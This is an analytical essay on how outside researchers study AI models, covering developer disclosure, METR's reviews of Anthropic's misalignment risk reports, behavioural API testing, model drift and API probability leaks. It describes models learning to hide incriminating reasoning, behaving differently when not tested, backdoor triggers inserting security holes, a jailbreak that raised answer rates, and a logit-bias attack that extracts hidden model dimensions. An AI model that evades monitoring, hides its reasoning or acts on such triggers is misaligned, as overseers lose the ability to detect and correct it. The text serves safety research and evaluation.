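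OpenAI disclosed far less about GPT-4 in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a Transformer (the standard design for language models) trained on public and licensed data, then adjusted using human ratings. It gives no further details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". A company worried only about competitors would have withheld the same details, so outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted. OpenAI promised to share more with additional third parties, who would advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

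Outside researchers had to guess how GPT-4 was built. In *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), one group calculated that a conventional model of the size they were considering would have needed about 28 trillion training tokens, some 60 times what was available for GPT-3. They therefore speculated that GPT-4 was closer to a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of its weights for each token. Their reasoning was sensible, but it gave safety researchers little they could rely on.

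OpenAI did publish more about GPT-4's behaviour. According to the survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), later releases copied the GPT-4 report's style of presenting test scores, safety disclosures and admitted weaknesses together. OpenAI acknowledged, for instance, that the model made things up and could not learn from experience after release. These disclosures are more useful for deciding whether to use a model than for working out why it fails.

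Method papers also faced new obstacles. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing research. Its sources were seven current and former scientists there, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and authors often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the transformer papers "for general use", according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and OpenAI built GPT on it.

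A six-month delay to a paper on a new architecture does little harm to safety research. But Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the scientists also told the newspaper DeepMind had held back research showing weaker performance by Google's own models and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Holding back such results protects a company's reputation, or its relations with a competitor, more than any technical lead. These accounts come from unnamed staff. DeepMind answered that the new process spares researchers wasted effort by settling early what they can publish, and that the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

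### System cards and outside evaluators

A system card is most useful when it is published with the model, because that is when customers decide whether to rely on the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one, although it had promised at an international summit in 2024 to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. Fortune (2025) reported that Google published a simplified six-page version three weeks later. British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust.

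Some developers now ask outside evaluators to contribute to their system cards, but these evaluators increasingly depend on what the developer tells them, which makes their assessments less independent. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, it ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had evaluated had failed, so the tasks could not establish an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this judgement partly on past trends and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic.

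By September the balance had shifted further. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR's own tests, run over ten business days through an API that showed the model's reasoning, only supplemented this evidence. Anthropic could also review and edit the summary before it went into the system card, though METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all of this on its website, but a reader who notices only that an outside evaluator contributed to the card could easily assume that METR had measured the model's abilities itself.

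### What the Transparency Index measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the most systematic attempt to track what developers publish. For the third edition, in December 2025, Wan and colleagues drew up 100 indicators: 34 on what goes into a model (such as data and computing power), 30 on the model and its tests, and 36 on its distribution and use. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of those 13 submitted reports on their own practices. The team gathered public information on the other six, using AI agents to help search and people to check the findings. Companies could then clarify their practices.

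IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Among the six companies that appeared in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-last. Meta's score dropped by 29 points in the final year.

Companies usually publish test results, but Wan and colleagues found that few give enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports. Disclosing this overlap lowered the safety score of the hypothetical Larch. OpenAI published a version of this disclosure for GPT-3, so commercial secrecy can hardly be the whole explanation. Developers may not want to do the work or lower their own scores.

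The index is a poor guide to which companies are easiest to study for safety. Each indicator counts for one point, so a company earns as much for describing its organisational chart as for releasing the code and prompts behind its risk tests. Scores also depend on effort, and companies that prepare their own reports do considerably better. The index records whether a company has disclosed something, but not whether the disclosure is true.

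### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Risk reports are more ambitious than system cards, and Anthropic's are among the most detailed. Its first came out in February 2026. The second, published in August, is 186 pages long and covers February to July. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) identifies the main changes. Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which led it to revise its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk.

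A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its argument about misalignment as eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. The next three are that known misalignment should do little harm, that severe, undetected misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely, and that misalignment limited to certain contexts should also do little harm. Two more claims concern safeguards such as monitoring. The last two are that Anthropic has considered the right threats and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

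In simplified form, a catastrophe of this kind requires three things:

P(catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(capable, if misaligned) × P(safeguards fail, if misaligned and capable).

To use invented figures, a reader who puts all three probabilities at one in ten would estimate the risk at one in a thousand. A more sceptical reader might put the first and third at one in two but agree that the model is probably not capable enough, which gives a risk of one in 40, still fairly low. If a more capable model then raises the second probability to eight in ten, the first reader's estimate rises to one in 125 and the sceptical reader's to one in five. The reason for thinking that risk is low therefore matters at least as much as the rating.

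Outside readers can identify some of the weak points in Anthropic's report without inside access. Anthropic rates harm from undetected, pervasive misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated", so it relies heavily on such misalignment being rare. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence that such misalignment is rare.

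Anthropic also disclosed problems that outsiders could not have found by using the model. Mowshowitz describes several in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The company had exposed its models' written reasoning to grading pressure during training, which can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of that reasoning. It had also trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and had once left unrestricted agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Such disclosures help outside researchers decide what to investigate, and competitors learn little from them except which mistakes to avoid.

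### METR's review of the misalignment argument

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed this argument in October. They call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the report, without broader access to Anthropic's systems, so their main advantage over the public was a fuller text.

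Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk as of July was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to alignment training or safeguards, which is close to the view of the sceptical reader above. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

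Examples that appeared only in the internal version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public version would have reached a similar overall verdict but trusted the monitoring more, and so would probably have worried too little about the next model.

This could happen without any attempt to mislead. Failures are often the most sensitive examples in a document, because a detailed account of something the monitors missed may help somebody else get past them. Removing sensitive passages therefore tends to make the safeguards look better. METR's public statement partly corrected the impression without giving away the examples, though readers have to trust METR's judgement of how serious they were. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it but did neither, and METR made only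 minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback.

Small differences in wording can matter too. The public report stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that an overall factor above two seemed "plausible". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public sentence was consistent with these details but omitted how close the estimate was to two. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed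 the company's early warning threshold.

The evidence behind such judgements may be becoming harder to publish. When METR assessed four companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid speeding up other developers. How fast AI is accelerating research is a safety question, but answering it involves details of how the company does its research. Examples of failed monitoring seem much easier to separate from commercial secrets.

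Reviewers can question the company as well as read a fuller text. For a review of Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read five passages that were missing from the public version and got answers to over two dozen questions. During an earlier review, METR's follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about training methods that might make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Readers could not have found that problem in the text because Anthropic's staff had not yet noticed it.

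### RLHF and the commercial value of safety methods

Safety research can help a developer's competitors, though developers sometimes assume it can't and so treat it as something they can publish freely. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. They wanted to train systems to pursue goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down, and they used about 900 human comparisons of short video clips to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

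Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI explained how to apply the method to GPT-3 in 2022. Contractors first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same request, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r. It learned scores that fit the rankings according to

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

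If A scores two points more than B, for example, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 88% of the time. Finally, the team trained the language model to produce answers with high scores, subtracting a penalty from the score if the model drifted too far from how it wrote before. Without the penalty, a model can learn to produce strange text that the reward model happens to rate highly.

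The results were good for safety. The trained models gave truthful answers about twice as often on one test, and when summarising or answering from a supplied text they made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They were also much better products. People preferred answers from a trained model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which was about 135 times larger and therefore much more expensive to run. The extra training for the largest model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT later that year. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) attributes GPT-4's safer responses to six months of further alignment work, in which the RLHF training included an extra reward for safety.

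Competitors could read the published work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Meta used RLHF for the chat version of Llama 2 in 2023, although it still had to collect more than a million of its own human comparisons of model responses.

Christiano argued in 2023 that imitating good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF, and that RLHF therefore made little difference to companies' revenue at the time. This is a reasonable objection to blaming RLHF for the whole chatbot boom, but the published method may still have been useful to competitors, several of which chose to spend heavily on it.

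Once outside researchers knew that companies were training models on human approval, they could predict that the models would learn to please their raters, and test for it. In 2023 Casper and about thirty co-authors catalogued the method's general weaknesses, including raters who reward convincing answers over correct ones. But outside researchers could not check how any particular company had instructed its raters unless the company published those instructions too.

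People still argue about whether this kind of research does more good than harm. *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (Halberstadt, 2026) sets out both sides. Critics think today's methods probably won't work on superintelligent systems, and that companies need these methods to release products, so the research speeds up AI without making it safer. Defenders reply that the methods may teach us how to align such systems, or at least let people safely use models a generation or two beyond what they otherwise could. The defenders have a stronger case for publishing the research than for only doing it, because a competitor that copies a safety method may also end up with a safer model.

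Methods for finding a model's faults are probably less commercially risky to publish than methods for training them away. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) described fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, and explained where each falls short. A competitor that adopts these methods learns more about its own model's flaws, but still has to fix them. Finding faults sooner can help it release its product sooner, but that benefit is much smaller than that of offering a model that customers prefer to one 135 times its size.

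## Access through a text-only API

An API lets outsiders put their own questions to a model instead of relying on what its developer reports. A text-only API returns the model's answers without data such as token probabilities or raw reasoning. This is black-box access, and it usually requires only an account and some money.

### How a behavioural study works

Researchers choose prompts, collect answers, grade them and estimate how often a behaviour occurs. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used this method to measure how readily chatbots encourage delusions.

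The team's prompts came from the chat logs of 18 people who had reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The team picked 589 excerpts, mostly about 20 messages long, and removed identifying details. It sent each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages and recorded the reply. For the next prompt it went back to the original log, so every model received the same history. Another model, GPT-5.1, scored the replies from 0 to 10 for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm, and the team counted every score above a cutoff.

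Researchers don't need OpenAI's help to estimate how often its models show a behaviour, because they can calculate the share of replies that show it. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviours in 50.3% of its replies and the newer GPT-5.4 in 15.6%. GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant cases, while Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, did so in 5%.

The team deliberately chose conversations that had gone badly, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. Of the original replies, most of which GPT-4o had written, 86.2% showed delusional behaviours. GPT-4o did much better when it answered the same messages again. This is expected, because selecting the worst conversations also selects replies that were unusually bad by chance, and the chatbot won't repeat all of them.

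Every such rate has a margin of error. If a behaviour appears in n independent answers at rate r, the standard error is √(r(1−r)/n). For a rate of 20% in 400 answers, this is two percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 16% and 24%. Answers from the same conversation resemble one another, which widens the real margin, and all of Moore and colleagues' prompts come from just 18 people.

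It is easy to read too much into small rates. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) gives the example of a study that reports a rise in misbehaviour from 0.4% to 0.9%. With 1,000 answers each time, that would be a rise from four bad answers to nine, and chance produces gaps like that fairly often. Kaplan recommends sampling an unchanged model twice to see how much the two results differ.

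The grader makes mistakes too. Moore and colleagues' grader was right 77.9% of the time when checked against people's judgements. Suppose a grader catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and the model misbehaves 2% of the time. The grader will then flag

0.80 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 6.5%

of the answers, over three times the true rate. If the developer halves the true rate to 1%, the flagged share falls to 5.75%. The drop of 0.75 points is fairly close to the real improvement of one point, because most of the false alarms cancel out. An imperfect grader can therefore be better at detecting a change than at measuring a level, provided its own habits stay the same.

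Results from an API study may not hold for the app that most people use, because the two can behave differently. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared them over 56 conversations of 20 turns each. A third model played a troubled user, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand. GPT-4o behaved badly nearly twice as much through the API as in the app, and the app version referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller and in the opposite direction, so researchers can't apply a standard correction. OpenAI had described these API versions as a way to evaluate the models in the app. The comparison covers only 14 scenarios, but it suggests that API results are safer to apply to products built on the API than to the developer's own chatbot.

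### Rare behaviours

Text-only access is less useful for behaviour that seldom occurs. If a model misbehaves with probability p on each query, and the queries are independent, the chance that n queries all miss the behaviour is

(1 − p)^n.

If a model fails on 1 in 10,000 queries, a tester who sends 10,000 queries has about a 37% chance of seeing no failures. Sending 30,000 queries cuts that chance to about 5%. More generally, a tester who sees no failures in n queries can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. So 30,000 queries without a failure rule out rates much above 1 in 10,000, but are only weak evidence against a rate of 1 in 100,000.

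Rare failures matter in a popular product. Kirgis and colleagues cite an October 2025 figure of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users. If each user sent only one message a week, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 messages would happen 8,000 times a week.

Grading errors make rare failures harder to find. If a model fails once in 10,000 answers, a tester should expect about three failures in 30,000. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of good answers would also produce about 300 false alarms, and someone would have to read every flagged answer to find the real failures.

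### Behaviours that need a trigger

The probability p depends on the tester's prompts as well as on the model. If T(x) is the share of the tester's queries that use prompt x, and q(x) is the chance that the model misbehaves on that prompt, then

p = Σ T(x) q(x),

where the sum runs over all possible prompts. Suppose that a coding model adds a security hole whenever a prompt mentions one particular bank, and never otherwise. Then p is simply the share of test prompts that mention the bank. If none do, p is zero, and the chance of missing the flaw is 100% however many queries the tester sends. The bank's own programmers would run into it every time.

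Finding a well-hidden trigger by guessing is impractical. A sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10^16 possibilities, and trying them all at a million per second would take over 300 years.

Some triggers are much easier to find. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put 100 sensitive questions to the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. It directly answered 2% of them when asked plainly, and all of them when the prompt included a popular jailbreak, a story in which the model plays an amoral chatbot. A tester who used only plain questions would have thought the model very safe, but anyone could have tried this jailbreak because it was public.

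Long conversations can have a similar but milder effect. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to their prompts, failures to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Many tests use a single short question, so they would miss this.

A model's default settings can also hide misbehaviour. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, a model whose training advice was three-quarters harmful answered test questions about as well as one trained only on correct advice. The misbehaviour rose steadily with the share of harmful advice when reasoning was switched off. The model is small and Kaplan induced the flaw on purpose, but an outsider who tested only the default setting would have missed it. Testing with reasoning off as well takes little extra effort where the API allows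 it.

The hardest trigger to test for is one that changes a model's behaviour only when it is not being tested. Kaplan notes that a model which behaves differently on test-like questions can defeat any behavioural measurement. Larger samples don't help, since every extra query is also a test. Kaplan found that the questions that looked most like tests did not show less of the induced change, but could not rule the problem out. Replaying real conversations, as Moore and colleagues did, probably makes tests harder to recognise, but an outsider who sees only text has no good way to confirm that it worked.

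### Changes in graders and models

Researchers who repeat an API study may get a different answer because a company has since changed something, such as the tool that grades the text. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) studied the Perspective API, a commercial service that many researchers used to score the toxicity of text. In February 2023, they rescored about 99,000 prompts that other researchers had scored by 2020. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676.

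The team also rescored the answers of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that was then about six months old. On its main toxicity measure, 13 models got a different score and 24 moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. Newer versions of Perspective generally gave lower scores, so comparing a new method's fresh scores with an older method's published ones would have made the new method look better than it was. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish the models' answers so others can rescore everything with one version of the grader. The same advice applies to studies that use a commercial language model as the grader, as Moore and colleagues did.

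Other differences come from the model under test. Chen and colleagues compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that in their original test of 500 numbers, the share that GPT-4 correctly identified as prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers concluded that the model had become less capable.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that every number in Chen and colleagues' test was prime. It reported that, when given composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". It argued that the model's behaviour had changed but that nothing in the study showed a loss of capability. Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and accuracy on the balanced test fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. They traced part of the fall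 to the June version not following an instruction to reason step by step. Its answers averaged about four characters, compared with 638 in March.

The coding test had a similar problem. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written dropped from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. With the marks removed, the share of correct programs rose from 52% to 70%.

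Safety researchers often care about behaviour itself, even though the critics were right about capability. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of the sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. With the jailbreak, the figure fell from 78% to 31%. A safety study done in March would have overstated the risk in June.

Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered side by side, so a researcher could avoid this kind of change by requesting one version by name. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether a dated version stays the same. In September 2025 and again a year later, Facchini sent 5,400 requests to the same dated version of GPT-4.1, asking it to decide how much to invest in a startup. The requests all used the same pitch but varied the founder's name and university.

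In 2025 the model gave founders from elite universities about €17,000 more than others, and in 2026 about €13,000 more. It also favoured French names over white American ones in 2025, but not in 2026. If nothing had changed, a shift this large in the overall pattern would occur by chance about once in 200 times. But none of the individual effects passed a stricter test that allowed for the small number of founder names, and Facchini had not recorded which model the server reported using in 2025. OpenAI states that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter an unchanged model's output, which may explain the shift. The study is reasonable evidence, though not proof, that a dated model name doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour.

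Results can also change quickly. Facchini tested Claude Fable 5.1 twice, five weeks apart, and the model's bonus for elite founders rose from about €37,000 to about €71,000. This change did pass the stricter test, but its cause is unknown. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5's behaviour on their delusion test reversed within two months under a single API name. The name ended in "latest", and OpenAI could point it at a new version at any time.

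### Checking which model an API serves

A researcher who names a model in a request has to trust that the server runs it. Commercial services that offer models with open weights sometimes store the weights at lower precision to save money, or alter the model in other ways. An outsider can check these models. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models across nine commercial services.

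Their test compares answers from the service with answers from a trusted copy. For any two answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token. If S is the average count for two answers from the service, C for two from the trusted copy, and M for one of each, the test statistic is

S + C − 2M.

If the service runs the same model, mixed pairs match about as often as pairs from the same source, and the statistic is near zero. If same-source pairs instead match at 12 positions on average and mixed pairs at only 9, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To see whether chance could explain this, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the statistic each time.

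The test typically detected altered models 77% of the time in trials, using about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts, and each check cost less than a dollar. It flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints, whereas chance would account for only one or two at the 5% false-alarm rate that Gao and colleagues used in their trials. Some of the endpoints differed more from Meta's model than an entirely different model would have. Later work reduced the number of answers needed from the service. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that compares one answer per prompt from the service with about 100 from a copy of the model that the tester runs.

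Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model, so they can only compare an API with its own past answers. That can reveal a change but not whether the original was the advertised model. (Where an API reports token probabilities, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, can detect a single step of fine-tuning very cheaply.)

Researchers who use resellers also risk testing a different model from the one they requested. Some can't buy access directly because of price or regional restrictions, so they use unofficial services that claim to pass requests on to models such as GPT-5. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), researchers from the CISPA Helmholtz Center and the University of Waterloo found that 187 academic papers had used 17 of these services. They examined three of the services closely, and 45.83% of the checks on model identity failed. They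 didn't rerun the papers' experiments, so it is unclear how many published results are wrong.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine developers that sell API access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model on its servers was the one it had tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't say which of the dated versions in the API produced them. Anthropic came closest, by naming the exact version it had evaluated.

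Outside checks of system cards are weaker when researchers can't tell which model version or filter they are testing. If a researcher finds twice as many failures as the card reports, the developer may have made a mistake, or the researcher may have tested a different version or encountered a different filter. Developers could fix part of the problem by giving each version a permanent label, which would reveal nothing a competitor could use. Replicate, a company that hosts models, labels each version with a hash, a short code calculated from its contents that changes if the contents do. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that permanent labels are practical.

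### Retired models

Developers also shut down old models, and outside researchers can then no longer repeat studies of them. The *Deprecation notice* thread on OpenAI's developer forum contains an email from the company about upcoming shutdowns and a longer list of dates compiled by a user. According to the user's list, the last of the four model versions in Chen and colleagues' study was due to be shut down on 23 October 2026. The API version of GPT-4o that Kirgis and colleagues tested was shut down in February 2026, about two months before their paper came out. GPT-5 and the reasoning model o3 are due to be shut down on 11 December.

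Facchini had the same problem with the four models in the 2025 experiment. Two had been shut down within a year, and a third had disappeared from the service Facchini used. OpenAI has scheduled the fourth, GPT-4.1, to be shut down in January 2027, with three months' notice, although it promises six in its policy. Across the companies Facchini studied, stated notice periods ranged from none to six months, and no contract guaranteed that a model would remain available or unchanged.

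An old study of a model can still be a useful guide to its successors. All the models Facchini tested favoured founders from elite universities in every run, but the form of the bias could change. DeepSeek's 2025 model gave funded elite founders about €30,000 more than other funded founders, and was seven percentage points more likely to fund elite founders. With its successor, the difference in amount fell to about €9,000, but the difference in the chance of funding rose to 33 points. Someone who relied on the old audit and checked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had mostly gone.

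Researchers can preserve part of the evidence by publishing every prompt and answer. Others can then regrade the answers, but once the model is retired, they can't ask it a follow-up question or try a new trigger unless the developer restores access. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its released models for as long as the company exists, so it could in principle reopen a retired model to researchers. Competitors would gain little from access to a model that several newer ones had surpassed.

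### Terms of service and safe harbours

Researchers who test for dangerous behaviour have to send the kinds of request that developers forbid. An automated abuse filter can't easily distinguish a researcher's thousand attempts to get instructions for a weapon from a malicious user's. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, reviewed six developers and found that researchers could lose their accounts when developers enforced their terms, and that few developers offered an adequate way to appeal. A ban in the middle of a study can ruin it, and fear of a ban probably leads researchers to choose milder topics.

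Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments for AI developers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to take legal action over good-faith, public-interest research that followed established rules for reporting security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because losing their accounts could stop their work even if the developer had promised not to take legal action.

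The main difficulty is deciding who counts as acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues thought this decision should not be up to the company alone, as it then was at Meta and Anthropic. A developer has an obvious reason to judge research harshly if it embarrasses the company. But it also has to stop criminals who pose as researchers, so some outside body would need to check people's claims.

Other terms limit ordinary measurement. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers had terms that restricted or might restrict benchmarking, though these terms vary widely in strength. Cohere explicitly prohibits use for benchmarking, although it ranks near the top of their scorecard for disclosure. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI instead restrict the use of their services for competing products, which would affect a university only if read broadly. The risk is greater for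 researchers who also build models. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under a clause of this kind, and news reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create a safe harbour for benchmarking instead of leaving it to each company. To qualify, researchers might have to explain their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the developer within a set period. Notifying the developer after the test would be better, because a developer that knew beforehand which account belonged to the testers could give it a better-behaved model.

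## API features that expose more than text

Some APIs give users more than a model's answers. The five features that matter most to safety researchers are token probabilities, sampling controls, prefill, raw reasoning and fine-tuning. In 2026, OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service, and Anthropic restricted several of the others.

### Token probabilities

Researchers can learn more from each query when an API returns token probabilities as well as text. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) uses these probabilities to judge whether each harmful answer fell outside the subject of the model's training. The researchers asked a grading model to reply 1 or 0 and compared the probabilities of the two tokens. If "1" has a probability of 60%, a single query shows that the grader is close to undecided. With text alone, a researcher would need about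 100 queries to estimate that probability to within ten percentage points.

Probabilities also reveal something about how the developer built the model, as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of h numbers, the hidden vector, by a fixed matrix to get one logit for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, but h is usually only a few thousand. The logits therefore can't vary freely and always lie in a space with at most h dimensions.

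A toy model makes this easier to see. Suppose it has four tokens and a hidden vector of only two numbers, a and b, and its matrix produces the logits

(a, b, a + b, 2a − b).

Three prompts give the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 5). The user can't see these, only the logits:

- first prompt: (1, 2, 3, 0)
- second prompt: (3, 1, 4, 5)
- third prompt: (5, 5, 10, 5)

The third list is twice the first plus the second. Every further prompt will also give a combination of the first two lists, because the model has only two numbers to vary. The rank of a set of lists is the size of the largest group in which no list is a combination of the others. Here the rank is 2, the same as the hidden dimension. An attacker who doesn't know the dimension can find it by sending prompts until the rank stops rising.

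Real APIs made this harder. They reported only the few likeliest tokens, and gave the logarithms of their probabilities instead of logits. But OpenAI and Google also let users add a bias to the logit of any token they chose, for example to ban a word. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five beside the token R that the model already favoured. If z is a token's true logit and y its reported log probability, then

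z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B.

Each query gives four logits relative to R, and the attacker can find the hidden dimension from these differences just as well as from the logits themselves. If the hidden dimension is 2,048, the attacker needs slightly more than 2,048 prompts and the relative logits of about as many tokens for each. At four logits per query, this takes at least 2,048² / 4, or roughly a million, queries.

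With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five of its models, and OpenAI confirmed that every dimension they found was correct.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the final matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
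| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI asked the team not to publish the dimension of the GPT-3.5 models. But in the same month, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) reported the same leak and published an estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The rank of the model's outputs levelled off at around 4,600. The researchers guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and stray errors raise the measured rank. Most known models with that dimension have about 7 billion weights.

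After Carlini and colleagues warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack costs about ten times as much if users can't combine the bias with reported probabilities. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning a model's last layer, and Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that knowing its width doesn't help competitors improve their own models. Preventing distillation, in which one model is trained to copy another, is a better commercial reason for limiting probabilities, because the copy learns more from a full set of them than from a single chosen word.

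Finlayson and colleagues wanted developers to leave the leak unfixed, because it lets customers check what they are using. The space that a model's logits occupy works like a signature. In a test on saved checkpoints of Pythia, an open model, one checkpoint's output fitted its own space but not the spaces of the checkpoints just before and after it. A customer could record a commercial model's signature and check later whether it has changed. If the logits for a prompt have changed but the space has not, the developer has probably altered a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. If the space has changed too, the developer has probably retrained the whole model.

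This would help answer Facchini's question of whether a dated model name always refers to the same model. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that one signature for a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo costs about $400 to $2,700. The later test by Chauvin and colleagues costs far less but also requires probabilities, which some commercial APIs still reported in 2025.

### Sampling controls

Sampling controls let the user adjust how the software picks a token. The most common is temperature, T, which divides every logit before the software turns them into probabilities:

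p_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ e^(z_j / T).

Suppose only two tokens are possible and their logits differ by 2. At a temperature of 1, the model picks the likelier token 88% of the time. At 0.1, it picks the other token about once in 500 million tries, so its answers hardly vary. At 2, it picks the likelier token 73% of the time. Two other controls, top-k and top-p, exclude unlikely tokens.

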